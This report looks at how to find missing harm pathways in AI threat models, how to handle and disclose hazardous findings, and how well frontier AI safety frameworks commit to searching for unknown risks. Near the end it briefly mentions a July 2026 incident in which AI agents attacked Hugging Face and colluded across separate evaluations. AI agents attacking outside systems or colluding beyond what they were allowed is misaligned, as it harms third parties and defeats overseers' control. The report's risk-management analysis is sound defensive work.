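Comparisons of other techniques have similar limits. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it. To write misuse cases, analysts take each function of the system and ask how someone could abuse it. Each of the 63 students did two tasks, one with each technique. They seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct.

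### Yardsticks from outside the method

In all these studies, the list of right answers came from experts or from the method's own catalogue. Process plants and building sites allow a better test, because researchers can compare the hazards a team listed beforehand with those found once work is under way. A hazard the team failed to list then counts as a miss even if it appears in no catalogue. This comparison still leaves out hazards that nobody noticed.

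An AI developer can't inspect a site in this way, since a harm pathway may stay unused for years. The nearest equivalent is to seal each method's proposals and open them later. Plants also change more slowly than AI systems, so a high score on a plant would not show that the same method works for new abilities that appear from one model to the next.

### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts have used several of the methods discussed here, including red cells and the key assumptions check, for much longer than AI developers have, and call them structured analytic techniques. The RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies used the techniques more and more but did not systematically evaluate whether they worked.

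In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues compared intelligence publications that used the techniques with others that did not. The publications that used them generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications, but in some cases readers could not see the key assumptions or the logic behind a technique.

The broader range is mildly encouraging for gap-finding, which aims for breadth. But analysts who choose a structured technique may already be more open-minded, or may have been working on more open questions. A publication can also cover many outcomes and still miss the one that happens. Artner and colleagues proposed fuller reviews, interviews with analysts and their readers, and controlled experiments under conditions like those in intelligence agencies. Until someone runs such experiments, an AI developer who adopts a technique because the agencies use it is following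 their practice rather than evidence that the technique works.

### The evidence for each method

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gap-finding methods on an AI threat model. Govers and colleagues' workshops on AI impacts come closest, but they mainly tested the effect of AI assistance. The table gives the best evidence for each method, including evidence from other subjects. In the last column, "independently" means by people who had not run the exercise or proposed the ideas.

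| Method | Kind of gap it targets | Best type of evidence | Novelty judged independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based planning | A pathway dismissed because of an unstated assumption | Cases told by its developers | No |
| Red cell or outside review | A false premise or a weak reason for dismissal | Cases on AI; experiments on criticism of ordinary plans | No |
| Pre-mortem | A flaw somebody knows about but has not mentioned | Experiment, on a torpedo project | Partly; a blind panel scored creativity |
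| Practitioner workshop | A fact about the target that developers lack | Cases | No |
| Public contest | An idea from people the organiser would not invite | Cases | No |
| Morphological analysis | A combination nobody has examined | Cases | No |
| HAZOP and STPA | A failure in a procedure or safeguard | Cases | No |
| Language models | A combination people have no time to examine | Experiments, on research ideas | Yes, for research ideas only |
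| STRIDE | A known type of attack on a part of the system | Experiment, on software | No |
| Security Cards | An unusual attacker, motive or method | Experiment, on software | No; unlisted threats were left unresolved |
| Persona non Grata | An attacker missing from the threat model | Experiment, on software | No |
| Open-ended testing | Behaviour nobody planned to test | Case, the July 2026 incident | No |

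"Experiment" in this table means that a method has been tested, not that it has been proven to work. The pre-mortem compared well with brainstorming on a single scenario, and the software experiments mostly measured how well people found threats that experts already knew.

### The missing experiment

In a direct test, many teams would examine the same AI threat model for the same number of hours, each using a randomly assigned method, and judges would score the results without knowing which method produced them. The voice-model company's threat model would be suitable because it contains no hazardous information that isn't already public.

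Each team should use only one method, because people can't forget the pathways they found the first time. Every team should have the same mix of expertise, say an engineer, a fraud investigator, a payment clerk and someone from outside the field. The hours counted for each method should include training and preparation. Otherwise a method that takes 25 hours would be compared with a pre-mortem that takes one. One set of teams should get no method, only paper and an instruction to list pathways individually before talking. The published results of the Software Engineering Institute's comparison include no such group, so they can't show whether any of the three methods works better than asking people to think without one.

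The organisers could also delete a few pathways from the threat model beforehand and count how many each team restores, which doesn't depend on the judges' opinions. This count favours gaps that somebody has already found, so the main result should still be the number of pathways per team that the judges consider new to the register, plausible and serious. They should also report how many different pathways each method's teams found between them, using the same number of teams for each method, to show whether the teams found a wide range of pathways or mostly the same ones.

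The expense probably explains why nobody has done this. Teams vary so much that a small experiment would show very little. In the first two years of the STRIDE study, teams found 21.1 correct threats on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

teams, where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. If one method found 50% more than the other, d would be about 10.6 and n about 27. Two methods with four people to a team would take 216 people, and four methods would take 432. Spending half a day each, the 216 would use 108 working days, a modest sum for a large AI developer and a prohibitive one for most university researchers. The Software Engineering Institute recruited more people than that to study an aircraft maintenance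 application and a drone.

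## Whether to write a dangerous pathway down, and how to handle it

The voice-model company's threat model would suit such an experiment partly because criminals could learn little from it that isn't already in the news. An exercise on biology or critical infrastructure might turn up a pathway that no attacker has thought of. Careful organisers write out each pathway in steps, keep the rejected ones and send everything to several judges, so they may end up with a document that attackers would want. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written for a course on biological risks, warns that detailed attack scenarios "can serve as instruction manuals" if they leak.

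### Ideas, methods and attention

The usual term for this problem is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He describes several ways this can happen, and three of them matter most for a threat model.

An idea can be dangerous without details, because a person with the right training may be able to work them out. In the Arup fraud, the idea was that an impostor could attend a live meeting. A method is the detailed information needed to carry out the idea, such as which software to use and how to set it up. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, and one of his examples is a blueprint for a nuclear weapon.

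Drawing attention to a pathway can be dangerous even when the idea and the method are both public. Attackers have many options and don't know which would work best, so singling out the most promising few does part of their search for them. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A pathway register sorted by severity would help attackers in this way even if it contained no methods, which is a good reason to store the severity scores separately.

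Al-Qaeda's attempt to develop biological weapons illustrates how attention to a threat and published methods can each influence an attacker. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group to start its programme. A later RAND paper on disclosure adds that the group's deputy leader drew on Western scientific publications. The planned large-scale attack never happened, so attention and published methods were evidently not enough by themselves.

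### The case for restraint

People who study threats may be better at inventing them than the people who would carry them out. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue in an online essay about biological risks that biosecurity researchers are likely to come up with many more ideas than bad actors, because the researchers are often better educated or more creative than most bad actors and probably more numerous. They offer no figures, and the claim is less plausible for ordinary fraud, because many inventive people commit it.

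The argument is stronger for a well-run gap-finding exercise than for a researcher working alone. Organisers bring together people who each know half of a pathway, such as the speech researcher and the payment clerk, and few criminal groups have both. If the exercise works, it will produce pathways that attackers would have struggled to find.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle that needs several pieces of information. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to reveal, and it may be a practical skill or a general technique rather than an experimental result. An analyst can therefore do harm by supplying one missing step, even if the rest of the pathway is already public.

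An organisation that withholds a pathway can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. Information can also become more dangerous after its release. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists published online before anyone had the technology to make such an organism from its genetic code. For similar reasons, Lewis and colleagues think people should usually be more cautious when they are unsure how hazardous something is.

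When many people can each decide to publish, the least cautious one decides for all of them. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, is one of BlueDot's reasons for telling people to check their reasoning with others. If 25 analysts independently know about a pathway that should stay private, and each has a hypothetical 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

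### The case for recording and sharing

If a dangerous pathway exists only in a workshop participant's memory, defenders can't fix the weakness it exploits and evaluators can't test it. The next team may have to rediscover it, or may assume that the earlier team found nothing.

Writing down a dangerous pathway can also warn people who might otherwise follow it through carelessness. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a result that raised fears about the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create a dangerous virus without realising it. Critics thought the result could only help someone who wanted to do harm, while other experts credited it with prompting work on new drugs.

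Secrecy can also delay the correction of mistakes. In 2013, researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. Other laboratories later received samples and reported that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess a risk. But the correction came from sharing samples with a few laboratories, so the case is better evidence for controlled sharing than for publication.

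A threat modeller can make the same kind of mistake by keeping quiet about a supposedly catastrophic pathway when a specialist could have explained in five minutes why it would fail. Such secrecy can also affect a whole field. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, an online post about researchers in the effective altruism (EA) movement, argues that newcomers defer to senior people whose reasons they never hear, and that outsiders become suspicious of policy proposals when the advocates can't explain the threat.

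Both objections have limits. Gregory Lewis, replying to Crawford and colleagues, said people in biosecurity often keep quiet for reasons unrelated to information hazards, such as political sensitivity. A commenter on the other post suggested justifying each policy with the least hazardous argument available, since many defences against a deliberate attack would also help in a natural outbreak. Likewise, a client of the voice-model company could adopt a rule of confirming large payments to guard against ordinary fraud, without hearing about a new pathway.

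Trying to suppress information late can be worse than publishing it openly or keeping it secret from the start. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom considers rather dull, made it a bestseller. When people argue publicly about whether a scientific result should have been published, attackers also learn which result worries experts. Lewis and colleagues therefore want researchers to anticipate hazards before they start work, when they can decide to stay quiet without attracting attention.

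### What the choice depends on

The decision turns largely on how likely attackers are to find the pathway unaided and how much defenders would gain from knowing about it. A crude model can make this comparison explicit. Let H be the harm if attackers know about the pathway and defenders don't, q the chance that attackers find it unaided, and f the share of the harm that informed defenders can prevent. If the finders keep quiet, the expected harm is q × H. If they publish, attackers and defenders both know, and the expected harm is (1 − f) × H. Publishing is better than silence only when

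f > 1 − q,

which means that the share of harm defenders can prevent has to exceed the chance that attackers would have missed the pathway.

The finders can also tell only the people able to fix the problem. If l is the chance that this private warning leaks to attackers who would otherwise have missed the pathway, the expected harm is

(q + (1 − q) × l) × (1 − f) × H.

The table uses invented figures: H is 100, informed defenders can prevent half the harm, and a private warning has a 5% chance of leaking.

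| Choice | Expected harm if attackers have an 80% chance of finding it | Expected harm if attackers have a 10% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 80 | 10 |
| Publish | 50 | 50 |
| Tell only those who can fix it | 41 | 7 |

The private warning does best in both columns because of the assumption that a few informed people can prevent as much harm as an informed public. That is reasonable when a handful of suppliers can repair the weakness for everyone, but not for voice fraud, where each finance department has to change its own habits. If a private warning prevented only 5% of the harm, the 41 in the first column would become 77, and publishing would be the best choice.

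The model treats attackers as a single group, but Lewis and colleagues show why the type of attacker matters. If the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, they probably already know about an easily discovered weakness or will find it soon, so defenders can discuss it widely. Publicity could do real damage if the attackers are many and unsophisticated, because they might never find the weakness themselves. A pathway may attract both types, and whoever finds it then has to judge which would cause more harm.

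Nobody will know q precisely, but a gap-finding exercise gives some evidence about it. Attackers can probably think of a pathway that five of eight participants wrote down separately, but they may not think of one that a single specialist found after three days. Counting repeats could overestimate q, however, because the participants may know more than the attackers.

### RAND's disclosure framework

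Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) turn these considerations into a procedure in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. They wrote this working paper for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and has to decide which of its findings to publish. The paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it in October 2025.

The first review takes place before a project is approved. The lead researcher spends less than 30 minutes on a form, stating whether the work might reveal a new hazard or worsen a known one. If not, the researcher can skip the other questions about the hazard. Otherwise, the researcher describes who could misuse the information, how serious the harm might be, and how to reduce the risk. The form also includes a question about what benefits the world would lose if the project didn't go ahead or its findings stayed secret.

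If the project goes ahead, the team completes a second form within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, and reviewers compare the answers with the earlier ones to catch unexpected hazards.

The scores come from the second form. Four questions concern likelihood, on a scale from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). Atanda and colleagues adapted this scale from an American intelligence standard with seven ranges by merging the lowest two and the highest two. Four more questions concern consequences, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The project team averages each set, converts the averages into "anchored" scores, and uses these to find a cell in a five-by-five matrix. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

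| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Continue without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Continue, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Continue, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In Atanda and colleagues' example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so the team could publish its results but leave out the method.

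Atanda and colleagues admit that the matrix works badly for unlikely catastrophes, and they recommend especially careful judgement in that corner of it. Many of the pathways that worry AI developers would fall there. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can receive the same likelihood score, even though the expected losses from an event that would cost $10 billion are $1 million and $100 million. Averaging can also hide a problem, since scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average only 2. Reviewers should therefore read the individual answers as well as the final score.

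The organisation's leaders make the decision and can stop a project at any stage. They may consult an independent group of experts, but its advice does not bind them. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short. At an AI developer, the leaders making this decision might want to hide a pathway because it would embarrass the company or delay a product. Somebody outside the product team should check that danger is the real reason for secrecy.

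### Rules for an exercise

The RAND procedure fits a project that lasts for months. In a workshop, someone can write down a dangerous method within ten minutes, before any committee meets, so the organisers need rules that take effect immediately. The following protocol combines RAND's approach with practices from biosecurity and computer security. Nobody seems to have tested this combination in a gap-finding exercise.

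Before inviting anyone, the organisers decide which subjects the exercise covers and when discussion of a pathway must stop. One sensible rule is to stop as soon as someone starts explaining how to carry out a step, because evaluators can usually choose a test without those details. Another is to stop when a pathway could kill many people and nobody present knows of a defence. Participants agree to these rules beforehand, so that an interruption doesn't draw everyone's attention to the idea.

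They also name a hazard officer, who can stop a discussion without asking permission. This person should understand the subject, have no stake in releasing the product, and be able to get a second opinion quickly. The post on biosecurity governance proposes a similar resource, a hotline newcomers could call to ask whether an idea is hazardous and where they may discuss it. Participants should be able to consult the officer privately before saying anything to the group.

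The organisers can define four levels of detail so that everyone knows how much to write. The examples here use the Arup fraud because it is already public.

| Level | Content | Example | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | The kind of AI ability and the kind of target | Imitation of people, used against company payments | Anyone |
| Outline | The actor, the target and the step where AI helps | An outside group joins a video meeting as an executive and requests a transfer | Participants and judges |
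| Weakness | The safeguard that fails, and why | Staff accept a familiar face and voice as proof of identity | The evaluator who designs the test, and people who can fix the problem |
| Method | Tools, settings and instructions | Nobody writes this down | Nobody |

For voice fraud, participants can safely share outlines. In an exercise on biology, even an outline may reveal too much, so participants might write only a category on the card and explain the rest to the hazard officer. In the half-day session described earlier, two assistants post all the cards on a wall. If the subject is hazardous, the officer should read every card first.

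The officer keeps restricted details apart from the pathway register, in a file that only named people can open. For each restricted pathway, the register contains an entry number, a category and the officer's name. A later team can see that the pathway has been recorded without reading the details, and the officer can check whether a new proposal repeats it. The officer also has to collect notebooks, photographs of whiteboards and early drafts, because restricting the file does little if a copy remains on someone's phone.

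Participants should not put restricted details into any AI tool that the organisation has not approved for such material. A prompt to a commercial chatbot leaves the organisation's control, and meeting transcription software can create a written record that nobody decided to make. The governance post noted that an existing manual on biological information hazards gave no guidance on what people could safely discuss with language models or put in shared online documents. If the organisers use a model to propose pathways, they should run it on their own secure computers and treat all its output as restricted until the officer has checked it.

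A finding is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it. Experts on AI and biology consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that responsibility is split among agencies, jurisdictions and private companies, and wanted lasting channels for sharing information. Before the exercise, the organisers should find out who could fix each kind of weakness and agree on a secure way to contact them. The organisers should share only what the recipients need. One of Atanda and colleagues' expert advisers warned that it is very hard to control where information goes once a government has it.

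Finally, the organisers publish a summary that outsiders can use to judge the exercise. It can cover the participants' expertise, the method, the number of new pathways in each broad category, and how many led to a test or a repair. The organisers should avoid announcing that they are withholding an especially dangerous idea, because that would attract attention. Atanda and colleagues suggest publishing anonymised cases or overall statistics, so that readers can notice if an organisation restricts almost everything.

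Under these rules, some participants will say less when an officer is listening, and a restricted pathway will get less criticism from people who might have found a flaw in it. A confidentiality agreement can have similar effects in a public contest. Each restricted entry should therefore have a review date, and the officer should have to justify keeping it restricted.

### An invented finding

Suppose a developer holds an exercise on AI and critical infrastructure. One participant, a retired engineer, thinks of a way an AI model could help an outsider defeat a safety check that many industrial sites share. The engineer writes only "AI used against a shared safety check" on a card and gives it to the hazard officer.

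The officer hears the outline in private and consults a second specialist. They agree that the pathway is plausible and that no one else in the exercise has proposed it, so publishing it would probably help attackers. They also agree that two suppliers could repair the check for nearly all the sites, so a private warning could protect almost everyone. If the finding falls in the high-risk group of RAND's matrix, the developer can continue its work but shares the details only with people who need them.

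The officer adds a numbered entry to the register and stores the explanation separately. One evaluator reads about the weakness and designs a test of the model's ability at that step, without writing out an attack. The officer contacts both suppliers through the channels the organisers had prepared and asks each to reply by a fixed date. If a supplier does not answer, the officer goes to the regulator.

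The public summary mentions one new infrastructure pathway, one new test and one private report to suppliers. After six months, the officer reviews the restriction. If the suppliers have repaired the check at nearly every site, the developer may be able to publish the weakness, which would help designers avoid repeating it. If the repair has failed, the officer keeps the details restricted and asks who else could help.

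### The protein-design case

Microsoft researchers and their partners handled a real finding in much the same way. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to flag dangerous requests. In late 2023, while preparing for a workshop, the researchers found that AI protein-design tools could expose a weakness in this screening. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council read their early paper at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

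In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes how they then borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers who discover a software flaw keep it confidential until it is fixed. For ten months they worked privately with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to study the weakness and improve the software. They delayed public disclosure until the improvements were widely in use.

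Before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about what to release. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could check and extend the work, while others wanted to limit what attackers could learn. The team published the findings in *Science* in October 2025 but kept some of the data and software under tiered access, with stricter conditions for seeing more hazardous material.

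The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The researchers divided the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. They also arranged for material to be released when the danger declines, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently.

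The finding suited private disclosure because a fairly small group of companies and software suppliers could make the repair. Tiered access also avoids part of the problem in the botulinum case, since qualified outsiders can obtain the material and look for mistakes. But the committee must decide who qualifies, and a capable researcher without the backing of a university or company may find it harder to get approval. Most evaluators also can't afford an endowment, so they would need a shared organisation to store their findings.

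The account of this success comes mainly from the people responsible for it, and nobody can rule out that an attacker discovered the weakness during those ten months. The improved software also still missed a small fraction of the designs, according to *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a report from the American public radio station WBHM. In July 2026, many of the same researchers published another paper on the subject, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues).

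AI developers have begun to apply a similar idea to the models themselves. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI has a trusted-user programme for its GPT-Rosalind model and Anthropic has one for Claude Science. An evaluator who wants to test a restricted pathway may therefore need two approvals, one to read the finding and another to use the model.

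## How much AI developers search, and what the rules require

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for gaps, and outsiders learn about those decisions mainly from frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will identify, test for and limit the most severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most of the twelve concentrate on two to four named dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Developers consider this focus sensible, while critics object that nobody has promised to look for unlisted dangers.

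### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. To get full marks on unknown risks, a company must commit to a pre-release process for finding risks it has not already identified. It must also specify the time, resources and model access the searchers will get, and explain why their expertise is adequate.

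A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of this score and a search by outsiders for 30%. Amazon got 10% on both parts, so its total was 10%. NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 each got 10% on the internal part and zero on the external part, for a total of 7%. The other nine companies got zero.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Unknown risks before release | New risks after release |
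|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 25% |

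A company could have earned credit by committing to look for either a new category of danger or a new pathway within a known category, such as cyberattacks. Testing for dangers the company has already named earned little because it can't reveal a pathway nobody has described. Amazon came closest, with a framework that describes a network of expert testers who are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues gave it some credit for recognising that testers can discover things, but Amazon did not commit to asking the testers to look for new risks.

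The voice-model company could make a suitable commitment in a few lines. For example, it could promise that before each release, four people who did not write the threat model will spend three weeks looking for harms missing from the register, with unrestricted access to the voice model. It could also promise to explain how it chose them and to add what they find to the threat model.

The overall scores are a poor guide to how much a company has promised to search for new risks. Searching for unknown risks before release makes up a fifth of the risk-identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so it counts for 5% overall. Looking for new risks after release counts for another 1.25%. A company could therefore score almost 94% without promising to look for new risks.

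Meta's 63% for new risks after release is the best result in either of the last two columns. The company commits to looking for new risks once people are using a model and to adding them to its risk models.

Companies can't get much better at identifying unknown risks before release by copying one another's commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion. It would score only 10% for identifying these risks, compared with 75% for governance.

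### Commitments and practice

These scores measure published commitments, not what companies do in private. Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they could not tell whether the company still did it. They also gave OpenAI no credit for its Preparedness Challenge, although it was an attempt to find unknown risks. Companies can also fail to do what they promised. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

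The scoring requires judgement too. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an earlier score sheet with very similar criteria, gave OpenAI 3% for identifying unknown risks and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI zero. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, one of the three that scored above zero in the later rating. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

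The zeros therefore show that outsiders can't hold most companies to a search for unknown risks. These companies may still search, but they can quietly stop because they haven't promised to do it. Companies can also drop written commitments. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the 2025 version.

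Some companies have changed their frameworks since the rating, including Anthropic, which replaced its framework in February 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, credits Meta with publishing more detail on risk identification and threat modelling. It also notes that Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Adding these subjects closes some gaps, but it doesn't commit a company to looking for others.

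### The developers' reasons for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the developers' side. A framework can oblige a company to take exceptional measures, such as pausing the development of a model, so the Forum thinks it is most useful for risks with four features:

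- The model adds danger beyond what people could do with existing tools, such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for example costing tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible pathway to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible.

These are sensible limits on when to take exceptional measures. Few people would want a developer to stop training a model over a fraud the size of Arup's. Many developers also have broader policies for less severe risks.

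However, the four features help a company judge a risk only after someone has described it. Requiring a credible pathway is a particular problem for unprecedented harms, because a pathway may not look credible until someone has spent time working it out. The Forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about such pathways and must avoid becoming "overly speculative".

The Forum also describes a good deal of searching. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could help cause it, or start from a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow. They use forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. Meta's framework commits the company to threat modelling for each catastrophic outcome it lists, and includes example scenarios. Amazon's framework commits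 the company to working with governments, outside experts and other companies so that its thresholds account for "evolving (and potentially new) threats".

The Forum reports that "some developers" research risks beyond the current list by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts in other fields, but it doesn't name these developers or say how often they do this.

Developers can add a risk to a framework later, which the Forum considers an advantage. But it also points out that the extreme risks in frameworks typically lack adequate warning signs, so a company may have too little time to add a new risk and respond to it.

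Choosing the list more systematically can produce less familiar entries. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an analysis, similar to a three-dimensional table, of where people use a model, where a threat could come from and which abilities would make it possible. Besides the usual subjects, the seven resulting risk areas include collusion between AI agents, the least clearly foreseen part of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But the lab tested agents cooperating to commit fraud, which would not have shown that agents in separate evaluations might find and help one another.

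### MIRI's criticism

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies treat the dangers they have listed as if they were nearly all the dangers there are. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, reviews five frameworks that the companies have since replaced or revised. It compares AI development to walking through a minefield, where developers need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and have a way to avoid the mines they can't yet detect. The researchers found almost nothing in the frameworks about how to avoid dangers that developers can't yet detect.

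Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic, whose framework required it to make "a compelling case" that no threat model it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk. Yet Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of the framework's commitments because it did not yet understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues credit Anthropic with disclosing the omission, but point out that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it is small. This seems right, and it applies to any company that leaves out a danger because the evidence is immature. Cohere, for instance, excluded AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because studies of these risks often lacked clear threat models.

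Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they have failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, and to stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. This estimate would include something like the leak term that Murray and colleagues set to zero in their formula. Collman and colleagues also recommend a practice from the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones. Managers must then formally accept each known risk or have a plan to reduce it. A pathway register with a named owner would serve much the same purpose.

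Nobody knows how to calculate the chance of an unanticipated catastrophe. The capture-recapture method estimates how many pathways similar searchers would still find, but not how dangerous those pathways are. A company could put the chance at 2%, and nobody could show that it was wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that other people can at least criticise a published guess, and that the company can improve it as it learns more. That is a fair reason to publish one, but a firm commitment to search would be easier to check, because an auditor can find out whether four people spent three weeks looking.

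Collman and colleagues also believe that building superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster. Many developers would disagree, but they could still accept the argument about omissions, which doesn't depend on that belief.

Both this criticism and the SaferAI rating apply the standards of older industries to AI developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) partly supports them, finding that AI safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management. But it notes that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow-purpose systems. A general-purpose model can cause harm in many more ways, so copying those standards would probably not be enough to find them.

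### What the law adds

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning very large and far-reaching ones. A company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used inside the company. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

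Under a rule that fines developers for breaking their own commitments, a developer could be fined for skipping an open-ended search only if it had promised one. Its lawyers may therefore find it safest to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will".

Companies have already made changes of this kind, though there is no evidence that the law caused them. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's safety cases "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In the next version, they "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues note that the company's practice may not have changed, but outsiders can no longer expect new threat modelling to lead to a new safety case.

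The European approach is less prone to this problem because the company doesn't write the criteria. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but they did not match the criteria to the provisions. A zero in their rating is therefore not evidence that a company has broken European rules.

### After the July 2026 attack

The evidence for the AI Safety Index ends on 3 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show whether companies searched differently afterwards. The index recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before models are used broadly inside the company, rather than after, which looks well judged in hindsight.

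Since the attack, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published any change in how they look for risks missing from their frameworks. Anthropic's review of its old evaluation runs produced a useful result, but the company was looking for a kind of incident that OpenAI had just made public. To look for gaps in its threat model, it would also have to ask reviewers to report any behaviour in those records that the threat model doesn't explain.
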